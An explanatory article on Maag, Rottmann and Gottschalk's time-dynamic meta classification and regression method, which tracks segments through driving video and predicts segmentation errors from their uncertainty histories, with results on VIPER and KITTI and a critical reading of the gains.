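# Hanno Gottschalk on time-dynamic reliability estimates for semantic segmentation in video

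## Why a driving system needs to know which parts of its labelled image are wrong

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. Developers of automated cars use neural networks for it because the car has to locate the drivable road and everything on it. These networks are mostly accurate, but the labelled image alone does not show where they are wrong. Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019), in *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*, presented a way to estimate where the labels are wrong while the car is moving, when nobody can supply the correct ones. Their software follows each labelled region through the video, records how uncertain the network was about it in each frame, and passes that history to a small second model, which predicts how wrong the region is.

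All three authors then worked in the mathematics department of the University of Wuppertal in Germany. They released the paper as a preprint in November 2019 and published it in 2020 at ICTAI, an IEEE conference on tools for artificial intelligence. Kira Maag is the first author, and Maag's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Rating and Performance Improvement for Segmentation Networks by Time-Dynamic Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), describes the work at greater length. Hanno Gottschalk, a co-author of the paper, supervised the thesis with Matthias Rottmann. Gottschalk has been a professor at TU Berlin since April 2023, according to *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*, a profile by the Berlin mathematics research centre MATH+. He still works on the safety of automated driving.

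### What the network produces

A street scene might contain parked cars and a tree trunk in deep shadow. For every pixel, the segmentation network computes a probability for each class on a fixed list. These probabilities sum to one and are called the softmax output. In the middle of a car door, the network might assign 0.98 to car. On the shadowed trunk, it might assign 0.45 to person, 0.40 to vegetation and the rest to pole. The labelled image keeps only the most probable class at each pixel, so it labels the trunk as a person and doesn't show that vegetation was almost as probable.

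A segment is a connected region of pixels to which the network gave the same class. The Wuppertal group treats each segment as one predicted object. This is a simplification, because two parked cars whose outlines touch in the image form a single segment. Ground truth is the correct labelling, usually drawn by hand or supplied by a simulator. It is available for training and test images but not for a car in traffic.

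### When no driver is left to catch the error

The group made its safety argument most fully in an overview from the same year, *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the levels of driving automation. At levels 1 and 2 the software assists a human driver, who remains "the ultimate redundancy for the technology". At levels 3 and 4 the system can replace the driver part of the time, and at level 5 all of the time. An error that an attentive driver would have corrected can then affect the brakes and steering, so the group wants the perception software to monitor itself. They set aside the other obvious remedy, building redundancy into the rest of the car, though a manufacturer would presumably want both.

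The overview lists four ways in which such a network can fail. A false positive is a predicted segment that overlaps no true region of its class, like the person in the tree trunk. A false negative is a real object that the network misses entirely. An out-of-distribution object, such as a sofa on the road, belongs to none of the classes the network learned, so any label it receives is wrong. In an adversarial attack, someone manipulates the sensor's input to cause a false positive or a false negative. The overview deals with false positives and false negatives, but the video method deals only with false positives. It therefore leaves out the error most people would fear most, a pedestrian the network never marks. Maag took up false negatives in later work.

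Volkswagen had a direct interest in this research. Fabian Hüger and Peter Schlicht, who co-wrote the overview, worked at Volkswagen Group Innovation, which supported the work alongside a grant from the German economics ministry. Volkswagen also paid for part of Maag's doctoral research. But the experiments use public datasets and a publicly available network design, and the authors released their code, so outsiders can check the results.

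Maag gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and attributes the accident to "failed perception". The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next seconds the label alternated between vehicle, other and bicycle, but was never pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it predicted that she was standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it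 was concerned about false alarms, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

Maag writes that the system did not detect the pedestrian, although the next sentence of the thesis acknowledges the changing labels. The system did detect her and tracked her until the crash, but it misclassified her. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the distraction of the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone, rather than the system's error. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

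The operator was the backup, and she spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards the centre console, which supports the argument from automation rather well. The crash is weaker evidence for monitoring camera images, because the labels in the investigators' timeline came from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But it does show how two kinds of error can coincide. A region labelled vehicle where a pedestrian stands is a false positive for vehicle and, if no other segment marks her, a false negative for pedestrian. A monitor that flags the false vehicle therefore indirectly warns of the missed person.

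### Grading a segment

The video method extends an earlier one for single images. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, a paper that Gottschalk also co-wrote and Volkswagen also part-funded, set out both the prediction tasks and the yardstick. The yardstick is intersection over union (IoU). Call the predicted segment k, and let K′ be the union of all true regions of the same class that overlap it. Then

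IoU(k) = |k ∩ K′| / |k ∪ K′|

where the bars count pixels. The value is 1 when prediction and truth match pixel for pixel, and 0 when they do not overlap at all.

Plain IoU treats fragments harshly. Suppose a true car covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels a strip of 100 pixels down the middle as pole, so that the car comes out as two separate pieces of 450 pixels, both inside the true outline. Each piece overlaps the car in 450 pixels, and the union is the whole car, so each has an IoU of 0.45 even though every pixel in it is right. The adjusted IoU removes most of this penalty. Let Q be the union of all predicted segments of the class that overlap K′. Then

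IoU_adj(k) = |k ∩ K′| / |k ∪ (K′ \ Q)|

The term K′ \ Q is the part of the true car that no predicted car segment covers, here the strip of 100 pixels. The denominator falls to 450 + 100 = 550, and each piece now scores 450/550 = 0.82. The strip still lowers the score, as it should, because the network mislabelled it.

The adjusted IoU is never lower than the plain IoU, and the two are zero in exactly the same cases. The same segments therefore count as false positives (IoU = 0) under both.

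Meta classification predicts whether a segment's IoU is zero or greater than zero, and meta regression predicts the IoU itself, both without using the ground truth. Meta classification doesn't distinguish small overlaps from large ones, so a "person" segment that covers most of a hedge and one pixel of a real pedestrian does not count as a false positive. Meta regression can still flag this segment, because its IoU is close to zero.

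A meta classifier gives every segment a probability of being false, and the system flags those above a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a random false positive segment a higher probability of being false than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%. Meta regression is scored by R², the share of the variation in IoU that the prediction explains. A model that always predicts the average IoU has an R² of 0, and a perfect one has an R² of 1.

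### What the single-frame method achieved

The 2018 method, which the group later named MetaSeg, runs after the segmentation network and leaves it unchanged. For each segment, it computes 15 numbers that describe the segment's size and shape and how spread out the softmax output is across it, and adds the average probability of each class. On images with ground truth, it also computes the adjusted IoU. It uses these examples to train a logistic regression to predict whether a segment is a false positive, and a linear regression to predict the adjusted IoU. Both regressions then work on new images without ground truth.

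Rottmann and colleagues tested this on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes. They used two versions of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+. One is built on Xception65, a powerful design for servers, and the other on MobilenetV2, a fast design for mobile devices. For comparison, they fitted the same kinds of meta model to the segment's mean entropy alone, a standard measure of uncertainty. The AUROC and R² figures below are averages over ten random splits of the data, measured on the part not used to train the meta models.

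| | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU of the segmentation network | 79.72% | 61.85% |
| Segments examined | 45,194 | 42,261 |
| False positive segments among them | 11,331 | 17,671 |
| AUROC, MetaSeg | 87.71% | 86.77% |
| AUROC, entropy only | 77.94% | 76.74% |
| R², MetaSeg | 74.97% | 81.48% |
| R², entropy only | 49.02% | 49.12% |
| False positives caught / missed | 6,851 / 4,480 | 14,976 / 2,695 |

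Even with the stronger network, one segment in four was a false positive, and each image had about 90 segments. Many of the false ones are probably small fragments that would never affect the driving, but with so many of them, it makes sense to want a filter.

With an AUROC of 87.71%, MetaSeg still missed many of the stronger network's false positives. The last row of the table shows that, at the default threshold, it caught 6,851 and missed 4,480, or four in ten. Its accuracy of 81.9% over 45,194 segments implies that it also wrongly flagged roughly 3,700 genuine segments, about a third of all its flags. A rule that calls every segment genuine would reach an accuracy of 74.93% without catching any false positives. An engineer can lower the threshold to catch more false positives, but this also raises more false alarms, which carry safety risks too, as Uber's one-second pause shows.

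For the weaker network, MetaSeg missed only 15% of the false positives, with almost the same AUROC. Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of segments. False positives were far more common there and the two groups were not reweighted, so the classifier flagged segments more readily. AUROC is a fair way to compare methods on the same data, but an engineer cannot tell from it how many false positives will go undetected.

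The full set of measurements beats entropy by about ten points of AUROC and 26 to 32 points of R², but entropy was not the best single measurement, so the R² lead overstates the benefit of combining them. The 2018 paper also reports how strongly each measurement correlates with the adjusted IoU. For Xception65, the strongest correlation is −0.855, for a measurement of how close the second most probable class comes to the most probable, averaged over the segment's interior. Squaring that correlation gives the R² of a straight-line fit on this measurement alone, which is 73%, against 75% for the whole set. For MobilenetV2, the best single measurement gives 72% and the whole set 81%. Combining the measurements therefore improved the regression for MobilenetV2, the weaker network, but added little for Xception65.

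The paper reports a slight bias in its classification figures, because the validation data was used to choose the strength of a penalty on the classifier's weights. The effect is small, since a version without the penalty came within 0.01 points of the same AUROC for both networks. The method also works on images other than street scenes. On brain-tumour scans it reached an AUROC of about 92%, against 87% for entropy alone.

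### What a single image leaves out

Like the segmentation network, MetaSeg processes each image separately. But a car's camera records video, and Rottmann and colleagues note in their overview that when a single-frame network runs on video, some segments flicker: they appear, vanish and come back. A parked car is there in every frame and shifts smoothly as the camera approaches. The person in the tree trunk appears only because one class scored slightly higher than another, and a small change of light or angle can reverse that. How long a segment has lasted, and how its size and uncertainty have changed, might therefore help to separate real objects from false detections. Maag and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use such histories to detect false positive segments. This adds little computation because the segmentation already exists.

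Flicker is an imperfect sign of error. A real pedestrian also disappears for a few frames when a passing van hides them, and a life-size photograph on a billboard could produce a false pedestrian that stays steady from frame to frame. Using a segment's history also requires software that can recognise the same object across frames, and the Tempe crash shows how serious a failure at that step can be. Uber later changed its system so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. Maag and colleagues link segments only within a class, so in their method, as in Uber's original system, a region whose label changes from vehicle to bicycle starts a new history.

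## Following segments through a video and recording their uncertainty

Maag and colleagues' video method works on a segmentation network that is already trained, and leaves it unchanged. It requires the network's softmax output for every frame of a video and correct labels for some of the frames. They train the meta model, the small second model that predicts a segment's error, on the labelled frames, which can be few. One of their two datasets is KITTI, a set of street videos from Karlsruhe, and only 142 of the 12,223 frames they used from it had labels. The other, VIPER, comes from the computer game GTA V and has labels for every frame.

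The group's public code, *Time-Dynamic Prediction Reliability*, treats the network as a black box. For each frame it reads a file with the probability of every class at every pixel, the location of the original image, and the correct class of every pixel. It needs no graphics card, but the files are large. A VIPER frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 23 classes, which makes 47.7 million probabilities, or about 190 megabytes at four bytes each. At VIPER's 10 frames per second, that is nearly 2 gigabytes per second. This is manageable for experiments on stored video, but software in a car would have to reduce each frame to a few numbers per segment immediately and discard the rest.

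### Matching segments from one frame to the next

To build a segment's history, the software has to recognise it in successive frames. The tracker gives each segment an identity number and tries to pass that number to a segment of the same class in the next frame. It handles large segments first and leaves matched segments in the new frame out of later steps. It needs no training. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution* (2022), which reuses the tracker for objects the network was not trained to recognise, describes it as a heuristic.

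Matching relies on two quantities. A segment's geometric centre is the average position of its pixels. The overlap of a new segment j with an old segment k is

O(j, k) = |j ∩ k| / |j|

or the share of the new segment's pixels that also belong to the old one.

The tracker first groups segments within a single frame, giving two segments of the same class the same identity if they are less than 10 pixels apart. This helps when a thin object, such as a pole, cuts a car into two pieces, but it also joins two cars that are parked close together.

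The second step uses motion. If a segment was present in both of the previous two frames, the tracker assumes that it will keep moving in the same way. It shifts the segment's outline by the distance its centre last moved, then measures the overlap with each candidate in the new frame. A candidate matches if its overlap is at least 0.35 or if it overlaps more than any other candidate. If this produces no match, the tracker turns to distance. Call the old segment's last two centres c₁ and c₂, and the candidate's centre c. The tracker computes

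d = ‖c − c₂‖ + ‖(c₂ − c₁) − (c − c₂)‖

and accepts the closest candidate if d is at most 100 pixels. The first term is how far the segment would have moved since the last frame. The second is how much this movement would differ from its previous one. The rule can catch an object that slowed down and so fell short of its expected position. A segment that has been present for only one frame has no known motion, so the tracker just checks whether the two centres are less than 100 pixels apart.

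Suppose a segment's centre moved from (100, 200) to (104, 212), with the vertical coordinate first. The tracker extrapolates the centre to (108, 224) in the next frame and shifts the outline there. A candidate segment centred at (109, 226) has 900 pixels, 400 of which lie inside the shifted outline. The overlap is 400/900 = 0.44, so the two match. The candidate would also have matched under the distance rule. Its centre is 14.9 pixels from the last known one, and the movement of (5, 14) differs from the previous (4, 12) by 2.2 pixels, so d is about 17.

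The limit of 100 is generous. If an object had been standing still, the two terms of d are equal, so the rule allows it to jump 50 pixels within a tenth of a second.

In the third step, the tracker applies the same overlap rule to the outlines without shifting them. This can find a match that was missed because the predicted motion was misleading, for instance when a passing van hid half of a car and so moved the centre of the visible part.

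The fourth step deals with segments that disappear and come back, either because something hid the object or the network's labels flickered. If a segment was present in at least two of the last few frames, the tracker fits a straight line to its centres and predicts where the centre should be now. It accepts a candidate whose centre is less than 50 pixels from the prediction. If there is none, it takes the segment's outline from the frame where it was largest, moves it to the predicted position and applies the overlap rule again.

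The gap can be at most n − 2 frames long, where n is the number of past frames the tracker considers. Neither the paper nor Maag's thesis gives a value for n, so anyone reproducing the tracker will have to look for it in the code. For a related calculation in a later chapter, Maag fits a line to the centres from five earlier frames, which suggests the order of magnitude of n.

Any segment that still has no identity after these four steps receives a new one.

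The paper states the four thresholds (10 pixels, 0.35, 100 pixels and 50 pixels) without explaining how the group chose them. It uses the same values for both datasets, although 100 pixels is 5% of the width of a VIPER image and 8% of the width of a KITTI image.

### Where the tracker can go wrong

Maag describes the most visible problem, which is that neighbouring objects of the same class merge into one segment. In one example, a segment begins as a single car and later becomes a large region containing several cars. In another, the tracker followed a car segment for 255 frames, or more than 25 seconds, while its size and entropy changed sharply. The network segmented the cars on the right-hand side badly, which lowered the whole segment's score even though it predicted the other cars well. Such a history is little use for judging any single car. When a lone car drives away from the camera,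 by contrast, its segment shrinks steadily, and the tracker followed one such car for 85 frames.

The group could not measure how often the tracker fails, because no available dataset recorded the true identities of segments across a video. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution* later provided a partial test. In a simulated dataset with 62 unfamiliar objects, the tracker followed 24 for at least 80% of their frames and 30 for part of the time, and mostly lost the other 8. It switched an object's identity only about three times per 100 appearances, so the network's failure to detect objects probably caused much of the loss. The result is encouraging, but single objects on a road are easier to tell apart than parked cars in a row.

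The published rules imply further weaknesses that the group does not report as findings. The overlap formula divides only by the size of the new segment. If a 50-pixel fragment lies inside the old outline of a 5,000-pixel car, its overlap is 1, and it can inherit the car's entire history. If a 900-pixel car merges into a 2,700-pixel segment, the overlap is 0.33, just below the threshold, even though the new segment covers the car completely. The merged segment can still match as the best candidate or by distance. Either way, the recorded size jumps from one frame to the next, so the meta model may learn that such jumps are a bad sign.

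The overlap rule is also looser than its threshold of 0.35 suggests. Read literally, it accepts the candidate with the largest overlap even if that overlap is a single pixel, and the threshold only decides which other segments may share the identity. That could be deliberate, since a car that breaks into pieces would keep one identity for all of them, and Maag notes that several segments in a frame can have the same one. Later descriptions are stricter. *Temporal Performance Prediction for Deep Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), which Gottschalk co-wrote, restates the third step with the threshold alone. In *Improving Video Instance Segmentation by Light-weight Temporal Uncertainty Estimates*, Maag, Hüger and colleagues (2020) introduced a new tracker for individual objects in which even the best candidate has to reach the threshold. They also changed the formula to divide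 by the combined area of both objects, which removes the problem with fragments.

Because the tracker matches segments only within a class, a change of label also interrupts the history. If a vehicle's label changes from car to bus and soon back again, the fourth step can reconnect the car's track across the gap. The meta model therefore receives an interrupted car track and a short bus track, but no direct record that the network relabelled one object. The class probabilities in the history may contain some evidence of the change, because the probability of bus has to overtake that of car before the label changes.

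### Turning probabilities into measurements

For each segment in each frame, the software records how uncertain the network was. It starts from three dispersion measures, which describe how spread out the class probabilities are at a single pixel. Here p₁ is the highest probability at the pixel, p₂ is the second highest, and q is the number of classes.

- Entropy: E = −(1/log q) · Σ p log p, summed over all classes. It takes every class into account, and the division by log q keeps it between 0 and 1.
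- Variation ratio: V = 1 − p₁. It depends only on the most probable class.
- Probability margin: M = 1 − p₁ + p₂. Despite its name, it is largest when there is no margin, because the top two classes are equally probable.

With three classes and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.82, the variation ratio 0.4 and the probability margin 0.7. If the probabilities change to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the variation ratio stays the same. The entropy falls to 0.61 because one class now has zero probability, while the probability margin rises to 0.8 because the second most likely class is closer to the first. The measures can therefore rank pixels differently by uncertainty, which is a reason to record all of them.

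The software then averages each dispersion measure over the whole segment, over its interior and over its boundary. The group treats the boundary separately because networks are usually uncertain along the edges of objects, even when the label is correct. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same segment, and otherwise to the boundary.

The same split gives a simple measure of shape, the segment's size divided by its number of boundary pixels. A 10 × 10 square has 64 interior and 36 boundary pixels, so its ratio is 100/36 = 2.8. A 4 × 25 strip has the same area but 46 interior and 54 boundary pixels, so its ratio is 1.9. Ragged segments also have low ratios because many of their pixels lie on the boundary, and the group found that false or poor segments often have ragged outlines. But the ratio grows with size. A 100 × 100 square has a ratio of 25, so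 a large ragged segment can easily have a higher ratio than a small neat one. The meta model therefore needs the size as well to distinguish them.

Altogether there are 22 segment metrics, compared with 15 in the single-frame method MetaSeg:

- five for size and shape: total, interior and boundary size, and the total and interior sizes divided by the boundary size
- five for each of the three dispersion measures: the three averages, plus the whole-segment and interior averages multiplied by the matching size ratio
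- two for the position of the centre

The software also records the average probability of each class over the segment. These averages can show the main alternative to the predicted class, for example that a segment labelled as a person was almost as likely to be vegetation.

Five of the 22 are redundant for a linear model because they follow from the others by addition. Total size is interior size plus boundary size, and the two size ratios always differ by 1. For each of the three dispersion measures, the whole-segment average times its size ratio equals the interior average times its own size ratio, plus the boundary average.

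Maag reports how strongly each metric correlates with the adjusted IoU, which measures how well a segment matches the correct labels. A correlation of −1 would mean that the adjusted IoU falls in a straight line as the uncertainty rises.

| Average of | VIPER, whole segment | VIPER, interior | VIPER, boundary | KITTI, whole segment | KITTI, interior | KITTI, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
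| Probability margin | −0.87 | −0.84 | −0.61 | −0.90 | −0.89 | −0.66 |
| Variation ratio | −0.80 | −0.78 | −0.43 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −0.53 |
| Entropy | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.28 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.41 |

Of the three measures, the probability margin performs best on both datasets, and entropy, the most familiar, performs worst. The boundary averages are much weaker, as expected from the group's reasoning. But the interior averages are no better than the whole-segment averages, and are slightly worse for two of the measures, possibly because the whole-segment average already contains some information about shape, since it rises when a large part of the segment is boundary.

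A segment's size and its ratio of size to boundary have correlations with accuracy between 0.50 and 0.72, so larger and more compact segments tend to be more accurate. The position of the segment's centre has almost no correlation with accuracy, though it may help in combination with other metrics.

A segment only one or two pixels wide, such as a distant pole, has no interior pixels to average over. The researchers left such segments out of all their tests. They make up 19% of the segments in VIPER and 16% in KITTI, so the published results do not cover the thinnest objects.

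### Joining the frames into a history

For every segment in the current frame, the software builds one row of numbers. The row contains the segment's current metrics, followed by those recorded under the same identity in up to ten earlier frames. KITTI has 19 classes, so each frame contributes 22 + 19 = 41 numbers, and a full row has 11 × 41 = 451. The group built 11 versions of the data, from the current frame alone to the current frame plus ten earlier ones, to test how much the history helps.

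The meta model predicts a segment's accuracy in the current frame only, so the earlier frames need no labels. This is why KITTI's few labelled images can still be used with the unlabelled frames that precede them.

The row contains the segment's size in each frame but no direct measure of change, such as how much the segment grew or shrank, so the meta model has to calculate that. A linear model can subtract one frame's size from another's by giving them opposite weights, but it cannot treat sudden growth and sudden shrinkage as equally suspicious, because that requires the absolute value of the change. Maag lists direct measures of change, such as how well a segment keeps its shape, as a future improvement.

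Many segments don't last long enough to fill a row. On VIPER, the average segment lasted 4.4 frames. Segments with at least 1,000 interior pixels, roughly the area of a 32 × 32 square, lasted 19.9 frames on average. The figures for KITTI are almost the same, at 4.7 and 20.2. Both datasets have 10 frames per second, so the average segment lasts about half a second and the average larger one about two seconds.

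A segment that lasts four frames never has more than three earlier frames, and one that lasts 20 has the full ten only from its 11th frame onward. Long histories are thus mostly available for large segments, while a pedestrian who has just come into view in the distance will have little or no history. The typical row contains somewhat more history than an average of 4.4 frames suggests, because long-lived segments contribute more rows.

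The lifetimes depend on the tracker as well as the network. A missed match splits one long lifetime into two short ones, while car segments that merge can produce a very long one. The tracker also follows every class, including road, sky and buildings, which are in view almost all the time, so the average of 19.9 frames may overstate the lifetimes of cars and pedestrians of the same size.

Neither the paper nor the thesis explains what the software puts in the row when earlier frames are missing. If it fills the gaps with zeros, the row also encodes how long a segment has existed, because no real segment has a size of zero. A segment's age could well be informative, since false detections tend to flicker. Some of the benefit of a longer history might then come from the segment's age rather than from how its uncertainty developed. One could test this by adding the age to a single-frame meta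 model's input and comparing that model with one that uses the full history.

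## Training the error predictor and testing it on street scenes

Maag and colleagues turn these rows of numbers into training examples by attaching the correct answer to each, either the segment's adjusted IoU or whether that IoU is zero. They compared several kinds of meta model, all small. They prefer simple, interpretable models, according to the description of their code, *Time-Dynamic Prediction Reliability*.

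### The meta models

Linear regression multiplies each number in the row by a weight and adds up the results to predict the IoU. Logistic regression does the same, but converts the sum into a probability. With hundreds of inputs, either model can choose weights that fit accidents of the training data, so the group also tried versions that penalise large weights. Their logistic regression minimises

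Σ [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |β|

where y is 1 for a genuine segment and 0 for a false positive, p is the predicted probability that the segment is genuine, the β are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This ℓ1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which reveals the measurements that the model can do without. The alternative, an ℓ2 penalty, uses the squares of the weights. It shrinks large weights but rarely removes any.

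Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees. It starts with the same prediction for every segment, calculates how each prediction should change to reduce the error, fits a tree to those corrections, adds the tree to the model and repeats. Trees can learn that a measurement matters only in combination with another, for example that high uncertainty is a worse sign in a large segment than in a small one. A linear model can do this only if someone supplies the combination as an extra input. Maag also lists the ability to handle missing values as an advantage. This could help with segments too recent to have a full history, though Maag does not say in the thesis whether the group relied on it.

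The third kind is a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. It can also learn combinations, and Maag argues that one layer is enough because judging a segment is much simpler than segmenting an image. A small network is also less likely to overfit, that is, to learn peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. But even this network has 2,151 adjustable numbers when it receives one KITTI frame, and 22,651 when it receives all 11.

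For meta classification, the group compared ℓ1-penalised logistic regression, gradient boosting and an ℓ2-penalised neural network. For meta regression, they compared linear regression (with no penalty, an ℓ1 penalty or an ℓ2 penalty), gradient boosting, and a neural network with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty. In each of ten runs, they randomly assigned 70% of the segments to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, then averaged the test results. They repeated this for all 11 history lengths, and their tables give the result for whichever length worked best.

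### Results on VIPER

For the tests on VIPER, the group trained the Xception65 version of DeepLabv3+ on 5,147 daytime images without rain. The network was not very accurate, with a mean IoU of 50.33%, or 57.38% without the three classes it had barely learned (mobile barrier, chair and van).

They then ran it on 13 videos with 3,593 images, which gave 251,368 segments with at least one interior pixel. Of these, 85,291 were false positives, or about 24 per image. They drew 38,000 segments at random for the meta models, and each run used about 26,600 for training and 7,600 for testing.

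In the table below, the number in brackets is the number of frames used, including the current one. The neural network and linear regression rows give the R² of the best version.

| Meta model on VIPER | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guess | 66.07% | 50.00% | – |
| Mean entropy alone | 68.43% | 74.02% | 64.18% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 75.75% (8) | 83.44% (7) | 82.58% (6) |
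| Neural network | 76.62% (6) | 84.52% (11) | 84.58% (2) |
| Gradient boosting | 77.88% (2) | 86.01% (4) | 85.82% (6) |

The naive guess that every segment is genuine would be wrong on about 2,580 of 7,600 test segments. Gradient boosting would be wrong on about 1,680, which is a third fewer but still more than one segment in five. The paper does not report how many of these remaining mistakes are missed false positives and how many are genuine segments flagged as false. For meta regression, the typical error of gradient boosting is 0.112 on the IoU scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.178 for entropy alone.

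As in the single-frame study, entropy is a weak baseline. On VIPER, a linear fit on the best single measurement, the average probability margin, would reach an R² of about 76%. Against that fit, the 22-point lead over entropy shrinks to about 10 points. This is still a clear improvement, and larger than the one MetaSeg achieved with its stronger network on Cityscapes.

The penalties made almost no difference to linear regression, whose three versions reached 82.56%, 82.57% and 82.58%. The linear model probably had little need for them because it was trained on 26,600 segments.

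### KITTI and the shortage of labels

The KITTI experiment used 29 real videos with 142 labelled images. The method monitored the small MobilenetV2 network, which used public weights trained on Cityscapes and had a mean IoU of 50.48% on the labelled images. These images contain 4,877 segments, of which about 3,400 were used for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The group tried two ways of getting more training data. One was to run the stronger Xception65 network, with a mean IoU of 64.54%, on the unlabelled images and treat its output as correct, which they call pseudo ground truth. The IoU of a segment from the small network then measures how well it agrees with the large network. But the large network is also often wrong, and if both networks label the same tree trunk as a person, the segment counts as genuine. They may well make some of the same mistakes, since both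 were trained on Cityscapes and share most of their design.

The other was SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare cases by interpolating between similar real ones. Suppose one poor segment has a mean entropy of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.1, and a similar one has 0.8 and 0.2. A new example halfway between them has a mean entropy of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.15. SMOTE was designed for classification, so the group used a variant that can also interpolate a continuous target such as the IoU.

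They combined these sources into five training sets. The set with only real labels had about 3,400 segments, and the other four had about 27,000 each. Validation and testing always used real labels.

| Training data on KITTI | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, neural network | AUROC, gradient boosting | R², linear regression | R², neural network (ℓ2) | R², gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
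| Real | 85.13% (1) | 87.42% (10) | 88.68% (6) | 83.48% (2) | 87.16% (1) | 87.02% (5) |
| Real + SMOTE | 85.00% (7) | 87.00% (10) | 88.47% (7) | 82.06% (2) | 86.46% (1) | 86.39% (3) |
| Real + SMOTE + pseudo | 85.39% (6) | 86.34% (10) | 87.80% (3) | 83.38% (7) | 86.97% (1) | 87.51% (7) |
| Real + pseudo | 85.38% (8) | 85.70% (11) | 87.11% (4) | 83.62% (7) | 86.69% (2) | 87.45% (9) |
| Pseudo | 84.94% (6) | 85.12% (11) | 86.40% (5) | 83.43% (7) | 86.24% (3) | 86.88% (11) |

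Gradient boosting achieved the best AUROC (88.68%), R² (87.51%) and accuracy (81.20%, when trained on real labels with four frames). Entropy alone reached at most 75.81% AUROC, 71.05% R² and 68.66% accuracy.

For meta regression, gradient boosting did almost as well with pseudo ground truth alone (86.88%) as with real labels alone (87.02%), though the pseudo ground truth provided about eight times as many examples. This is probably the most useful practical result on KITTI, because a manufacturer could run a large, slow network over unlabelled video in a data centre and use its output to train a monitor for the small network in the car. The manufacturer would still need some real labels to check that the monitor works.

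In meta classification, however, replacing real labels with pseudo ground truth lowered the AUROC of gradient boosting by 2.3 points and its accuracy by 3.6 points, to 77.56%. This may be because a single stray pixel where the two networks agree is enough to turn a false positive into a genuine segment, while the IoU hardly changes.

SMOTE did not help much. Maag writes that it prevented overfitting when only the scarce real labels were available, yet adding it to the real labels lowered all six results in the table. The highest R² comes from a training set that includes SMOTE, but it is only 0.06 points higher than for the same mixture without SMOTE, far less than the variation between runs.

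### Better models or longer histories?

The method improves on the single-frame approach by 6.78 points of accuracy, 5.04 points of AUROC and 5.63 points of R², according to the paper's conclusion, which does not name the dataset. These figures are for KITTI, since Maag's thesis gives all three in its KITTI section, and the overview by Rottmann and colleagues gives two of them directly after its KITTI results.

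These gains compare single-frame linear models with the best model of any kind at any history length, so they combine the benefits of the history and gradient boosting. The first row below gives the single-frame linear baseline, calculated by subtracting the gains from the best results. The second row gives the best result from a linear model that could also use the history.

| KITTI | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
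|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame linear baseline (implied) | 74.42% | 83.64% | 81.88% |
| Best linear model, any history length | 76.69% | 85.39% | 83.62% |
| Best model, any history length | 81.20% | 88.68% | 87.51% |

About two thirds of each gain lies between the second and third rows, where both models had access to the history. Some of that could come from the history, if gradient boosting can use it in ways a linear model cannot. But meta regression achieved almost all of its gain without the history. The neural network reached an R² of 87.16% from a single frame, using only real labels, which accounts for 5.28 of the 5.63 points. The remaining 0.35 is well within the variation between runs.

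The baseline for the 5.04-point gain in AUROC also looks low. Single-frame logistic regression with real labels reached 85.13%, 1.5 points above the implied baseline. Measured against 85.13%, the gain is 3.55 points. Neither the paper nor the thesis says which training data the baseline used.

For meta classification, the benefit of the history depended on the model. With real labels, logistic regression had its highest AUROC with no history, although its accuracy peaked at ten frames. The neural network improved as the history grew, which is the paper's clearest evidence that a longer history helps. Gradient boosting gained less but was still more than a point ahead of the neural network.

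On VIPER, every model did best with more than one frame, which the group cites as evidence that earlier frames help. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if history made no difference and all 11 lengths were equally likely to come out best, a single frame would do so only one time in 11. The best accuracy on VIPER came with just one earlier frame. A fairer test would fix the model and the training data, choose the history length on the validation set and report the difference from a single frame. Readers can't make this comparison from the tables, which leave out the single-frame result wherever a longer history did better.

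### Too many inputs for too few segments

The group reports that all the models overfitted on KITTI as the history grew, and suggests this as a reason why longer histories sometimes didn't help. This is plausible, because the 3,400 real training segments amount to about 83 per input when the model uses one KITTI frame (41 inputs), but fewer than 8 per input when it uses 11 frames (451 inputs). A segment's size and entropy also change little in a tenth of a second, so most of the extra inputs are near-copies of one another that add little information but give the model many more ways to fit noise.

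Results from the bigger training sets support this explanation. With real labels alone, linear regression did best with 2 frames and gradient boosting with 5. With pseudo ground truth alone, they did best with 7 and 11 frames, respectively. More data let the models use longer histories, but the R² did not rise, which suggests that the older frames contained little new information.

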